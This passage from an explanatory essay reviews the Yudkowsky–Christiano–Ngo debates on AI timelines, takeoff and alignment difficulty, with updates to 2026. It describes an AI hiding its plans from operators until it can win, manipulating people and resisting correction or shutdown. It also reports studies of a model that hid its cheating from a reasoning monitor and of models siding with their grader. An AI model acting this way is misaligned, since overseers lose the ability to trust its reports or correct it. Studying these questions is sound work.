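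Karnofsky answered for Open Philanthropy that he used the report to set bounds on the date rather than pin it down. He argued that if even the computing done by evolution might become affordable within the century, transformative AI was more likely than not by 2100. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, so his critique hardly threatened that conclusion. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the exchange in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022). He noted that human inventions often come within a few factors of ten of nature's efficiency, which gives biological comparisons some value. He concluded that the report should change a reader's mind, but not by much.

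In August 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research might be enough to transform the economy. In a 2023 discussion she guessed that AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs by about 2036.

One of her inputs, the rate of algorithmic progress, was far too cautious. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Over five years, that rate reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 180, whereas halving every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of four. The error doesn't undermine Karnofsky's upper bound, but it concerns the prediction of algorithms, which Yudkowsky said was the method's weakest point.

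### How the forecasts stood in 2026

Yudkowsky doubted that just enlarging GPT-3 would give it the deep general ability it lacked. He expected something like GPT-6 to include at least one major architectural change. Christiano thought more layers, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough. In a later session with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

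OpenAI came close to testing this in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, then its largest model, which it trained mainly by the older method of predicting text. GPT-4.5 scored 37 per cent on a difficult American mathematics exam, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87 per cent. Reinforcement learning had produced a gain that extra size had not, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour.

It is less clear whether reasoning models were a major change. In 2021 Christiano had listed possible innovations and asked Yudkowsky to rate them. One was to have a model take random internal steps and to train those steps by reinforcement. Reasoning models do something close to this with their written thoughts. Yudkowsky said the idea sounded large. But reasoning models are generally still transformers, the kind of network that GPT-3 was, and Christiano had allowed for a new training objective. Developers now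 rely on both size and reinforcement learning, so nobody is likely to find out how far size alone would have gone.

Christiano was right that investment would soar. Yudkowsky had said that spending more than $50 billion on one AGI project would weakly support Christiano's view. In 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each spent more than that on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. But Christiano underestimated how quickly sales would grow. He guessed that a coding assistant might start at under $10 million a year and then double annually, reaching less than $320 million after five years. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding tool was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano also expected competitors to erode Nvidia's markup on AI chips, but by 2025 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world.

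His test for gradual takeoff has not yet been settled. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, November 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast for a rich country but far below 19 per cent. World output is growing at about 3 per cent a year.

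The speed of AI research has changed much more. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This resembles the first doubling that Christiano described, though he meant the whole field and METR studied one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

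AI has begun to speed up AI research inside a huge industry, as Christiano expected, while the wider economy grows much as before, as Yudkowsky expected. If progress keeps accelerating, the economy may not have time to catch up. A four-year doubling of world output that started in January 2027 would not finish until the end of 2030. If output doubled in a single year before then, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even if the models had improved smoothly.

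## The debate over how hard alignment is, and "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky expected AI to kill everyone partly because he expected it to advance suddenly. He also thought that nobody knew how to align an AGI and that whoever built the first one would have little time to learn. He explained why in a September 2021 online chat with invited guests, which MIRI published in November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. The first two sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky, also held in September, covered many of the same points.

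### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky estimated that others would take between three months and two years to catch up with the first builders of AGI. In the chat, he imagined DeepMind building AGI first and handling it carefully. Unless somebody stole the code immediately, another group would have AGI about a year later. Soon Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists and several intelligence agencies would have it too, and one of them would run it with enough computing power to end the world.

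The first builders would therefore have to use their AGI to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act. His usual example was to have the AGI design self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, and to use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He told Ngo that he did not intend to do this. The example stood in for another act, which he would not name but thought would be easier to align and just as unacceptable politically. He argued that if something much weaker were enough, people could already do it without an AGI.

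Nobody could check the work of an AI this powerful. People cannot read the DNA sequence for a new protein, or a long string of instructions for a microscopic factory, and foresee everything the result will do. One guest suggested checking the AI's arguments for a design instead. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could make people believe false arguments, so people would need a reason to trust the AI before reading its arguments.

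Developers would have to train the AI on safer tasks, where they could tell good behaviour from bad, and hope that the good behaviour carried over. Yudkowsky explained his doubts with an example from arithmetic. Suppose developers train a young AGI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, and then make it far more capable without retraining it. It will probably work out that the answer is 4, because the 5 is an exception to the general rules that make it good at arithmetic everywhere else.

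He thought training an AI not to manipulate people would produce a patch too. As the AI grew more capable, its general skill at finding effective actions would lead it to forms of manipulation that its trainers had never seen and could not recognise. The trainers could not mark the first disastrous action as bad and train again, because they would be dead. A guest objected that a useful AI would need deeper corrections than patches, and that designers would notice signs of trouble earlier. Yudkowsky answered that a clever enough AI would see the advantage of hiding what it was doing.

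In a note on the Ngo sessions, Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of his replies his "main" argument, because he chose each one to suit the doubts of the person he was talking to. He wrote the note in response to some unsuccessful attempts to summarise the sessions. A draft that Shah circulated the same day also used the phrase "main argument", and Yudkowsky asked him to change it.

### Ngo's objections

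Ngo agreed that it would be very hard to align an AI of unlimited ability, but he hoped that AI would be doing most of the alignment research by the time one existed. He thought an AI could understand the world better than people do while having few goals of its own. Humans evolved to survive in harsh surroundings and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science. Their genes also hold so little information that each generation has to relearn nearly everything, which favours flexible learners. Developers train neural networks under quite different pressures. GPT-3, for instance, could do some reasoning but soon drifted off task.

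Yudkowsky accepted most of this account of humans. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars. It could also drive blue cars, even if it had never seen one, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. Its makers might train it to refuse blue cars, but they should not expect it to lack the ability. In his view, scientific research and taking over the world overlap in a similar way, since both involve finding a route through a complicated world to a chosen result. He called this kind of search "consequentialism", meaning a way of thinking, not the ethical theory. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work may also lump them together too readily. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone unaware of the brain's separate regions for sight and hearing might assume that every thinking being had both senses.

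He was especially sceptical about leaving alignment to AI, which would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He thought both were more dangerous than designing tiny machines.

Ngo then asked about an AI that would only write plans for hypothetical situations and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky said this might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he said someone could make it dangerous just by giving it the real world as its hypothetical situation, and a plan that was hard enough to find could be deadly if people carried it out. Ngo wondered whether training could at least get an AI to spend 99 per cent of its thinking on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs such machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

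Soares explained the difficulty by comparing a plan to a laser beam. A plan that reliably changes history must stay on target when things go wrong, like a beam that has to get through fog and past mirrors. People's attempts to shut the AI down are like more fog, and their attempts to change its goal are like more mirrors. Alignment requires a plan that overcomes every other obstacle but yields to these attempts. MIRI calls accepting such interference "corrigibility".

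When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Ngo questioned Yudkowsky's trust in big abstractions. Yudkowsky had relied on recursive self-improvement in his debate with Hanson, but AI had since come a long way without it. Ngo said that anyone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have become less confident in recursive self-improvement, even without knowing what the surprise would be. He thought the same applied to consequentialism. Yudkowsky still thought he had been right about what a sufficiently capable AI would do. He agreed that there might be more surprises, but said that counting on one to remove this particular danger was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball was 37.

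Ngo also asked what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky offered everyday examples, such as the prediction that people who want money will look for ways around a rule that stops them making it. Ngo wanted something less obvious, and later explained that successful predictions would help him tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. His request was reasonable, because anyone who did not already share Yudkowsky's intuition had little to test it with. Yudkowsky had said that people might need exercises to grasp the idea, and that he had not worked out what the exercises should be.

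Yudkowsky put the chance that some "miracle" would save humanity at under 10 per cent, largely because people were not ready to use one. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars went on the market, though in November he softened this to a very tentative guess. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. He was more accurate in guessing that there might be online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, which xAI released in 2025.

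### Mathematics without disaster

In the first session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it did not, because he thought a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem just beyond human reach by memorising many patterns and searching very widely. He would have switched to that approach at once if a proof alone could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act consisting only of proofs.

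The dramatic progress came in 2026. OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that the model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

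So far Ngo's hope has held up, though the successful systems are general models rather than the narrow mathematicians he and Yudkowsky had discussed. Claude, for example, also writes software and acts as an agent, so these abilities have arrived together, much as the example of the cars suggests. Ngo had imagined an AI that reasoned well for a few days but lost track of its work after a week, because nobody had trained it on longer tasks. Companies had strong reasons to do that training, and models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

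Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who took part in the September chat under his own name, wanted computers to run only software that came with a proof that it would stay within safe limits. He expected AI to become good at finding proofs soon, and it did. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew what theorem to prove. One can prove that a network does its arithmetic accurately without learning anything about its goals.

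Ngo had also anticipated one of Yudkowsky's worries, that an AI trained on people's ratings might learn to seek good ratings instead of making good plans. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) tested for something similar in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. As Yudkowsky had feared, training had strengthened an aim that the designers did not want, but the system was too weak to do the kind of harm he had in mind. The experiment leaves open whether safety training would remove this aim or merely patch it.

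### Tallinn's and Shah's replies

In a follow-up discussion with Soares and Yudkowsky, Tallinn pictured dangerous AI as a pit. Ordinary improvements might carry an AI down a slide towards the edge. Once over the edge, it would fall, meaning it would improve itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be over the edge, but he was less sure how far below that level the edge might be.

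Tallinn asked what the start of a betrayal would look like in a real training experiment. Yudkowsky said the AI might at first plot openly, because it had not yet realised that it should hide its plans. Once it understood how its operators would react, it would start hiding them. The operators would be relieved and credit their latest training method, while the AI waited until it was almost certain to win. Tallinn accepted that by this point the battle would be as good as lost, and wanted to know more about how an AI would go from plotting openly to hiding its plans.

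Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI later produced a small-scale version of this change in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They penalised a reasoning model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. It did not need to understand that it was being monitored, because the training directly rewarded leaving the intention out. An operator who read only its reasoning would have been falsely reassured.

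Shah debated Yudkowsky in November in the log *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning was dangerous, that plans with a large effect required it, and that people would build AI capable of it. But he thought partial safety measures might work long enough to allow a pivotal act. He also thought an AI might turn out to have good enough goals without much effort, and that companies might agree to avoid the riskiest projects.

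Yudkowsky complained that optimists kept their proposals vague, which let them imagine a powerful AI when asked how useful it would be and a weak one when asked whether it was safe. Shah said he had the same complaint about stories of doom, which were vague about how the AI came to have bad goals. He suggested that AI might help with alignment by describing what each part of a network did, rewriting the network as readable code, or looking for inputs that made another model misbehave. OpenAI tried the first in 2023, when it had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, but most of the descriptions scored poorly. Yudkowsky thought such tools might show that an AI was planning to kill people, but would not tell anyone how to build an AI that wasn't planning to.

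The two then considered an AI that learned from people's ratings of its replies to emails and posts. Yudkowsky expected its problem-solving ability, but not its corrigibility, to carry over to more dangerous work. MIRI and its workshop guests had tried to describe a powerful agent that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do it, and had never succeeded. Shah was not confident either way about whether the email system was safe. The failed workshops support Yudkowsky's view that corrigibility is hard to define for an idealised agent, but they are weaker evidence about what a network will learn from human ratings.

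Shah also mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an AI starts out unsure what people want and learns from their behaviour. While it is unsure, it has reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. Yudkowsky objected that it would stop accepting correction once it became confident, and that nobody knew how to ensure that its conclusion would be right. Soares added that the point of corrigibility was to survive getting this wrong the first time.

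### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky had already talked about dying with dignity in the September chat. When a guest asked what researchers should work on, he said his first thought was "I don't know". He saw no way to win through hard work alone, but thought trying to "die with more dignity" would leave people better placed if a miracle happened.

Yudkowsky's verdict on the alignment field was "very grim". He said Christiano's ideas were all wrong, though he wished there were ten more people like Christiano. He thought Olah would achieve "far too little far too late", but was at least working towards something important. He considered most of the other work fake, pointless or predictable, and thought more money would only pay for more of it. He would have liked to work on unpublished experiments with perhaps five trusted people from Anthropic, and he wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep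 discoveries secret without harming their careers.

On 1 April 2022 he posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and proposed that people measure dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and doubling the odds earns one bit of dignity. Going from one chance in a million to two in a million counts for as much as going from one in three to one in two. This measure gives people a reason to keep working even when any one project can barely change the probability.

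The post ended with imaginary questions from readers. One asked whether it was all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answered that of course it was, or else it was a preview of what he might have to say later, and told the reader to decide which by working out what was true. Many people were confused, and one commenter said the post had brought them to tears. Bensinger explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes. MIRI had not adopted a new strategy, but Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic.

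Yudkowsky also told readers not to stake everything on a scheme that probably wouldn't work just because they would otherwise die, and not to treat the situation as an excuse for extreme measures. Bensinger had been worried about this too. When MIRI published Tallinn's discussion, he recommended an essay on why people should distrust their own arguments that the end justifies the means.

Jeffrey Ladish disliked the framing in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he found "dying with dignity" depressing and doubted that it would help him do so. His title comes from card games, where a losing player can play as though the few cards that could still win the game will turn up.

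### The reception and MIRI's turn to advocacy

Within days of the September chat's publication, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broke it down into separate claims so that readers could see what the conclusion depended on. Others responded with *What would we do if alignment were futile?* and *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. In LessWrong's later review of the best posts of 2021, one reviewer praised the chat as the first post to discuss concretely what different groups could do about AI without seeming political or delusional.

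Christiano replied in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, after Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He agreed that AI might well take power from humanity deliberately and permanently. But he thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, and that AI could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. He also argued that people could learn from earlier failures even if they had only one chance at the critical moment. He thought Yudkowsky relied too much on MIRI's lack of progress, given that few people had ever worked on the problem.

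Meanwhile, MIRI came round to an approach that Yudkowsky had argued against in 2021, when a guest in the chat asked about making the public afraid of AGI research. He replied that this might delay AGI by a few months or years but would lose a lot of goodwill, and that officials might conclude that their own country had to build AGI first. He added that even several major governments could not stop others from building it unless they were willing to start nuclear wars.

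In 2023 he proposed that governments accept some of that risk. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, his article for *Time*, called for an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary, by attacking a rogue data centre. One supporter cited the questions and answers in "Death with Dignity" to stress that the proposal did not license individuals to take drastic action themselves.

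In January, MIRI (2024) announced its own turn to policy and communications. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for "a very long time". Yudkowsky had dismissed a less ambitious delay, asking what use two more years would be if nobody knew what to do with them. A halt without a fixed end at least avoids that objection.

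Christiano has also become more alarmed. In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He was worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He had described a similar danger in 2019, so he had not simply adopted Yudkowsky's view, but he now expected it much sooner.
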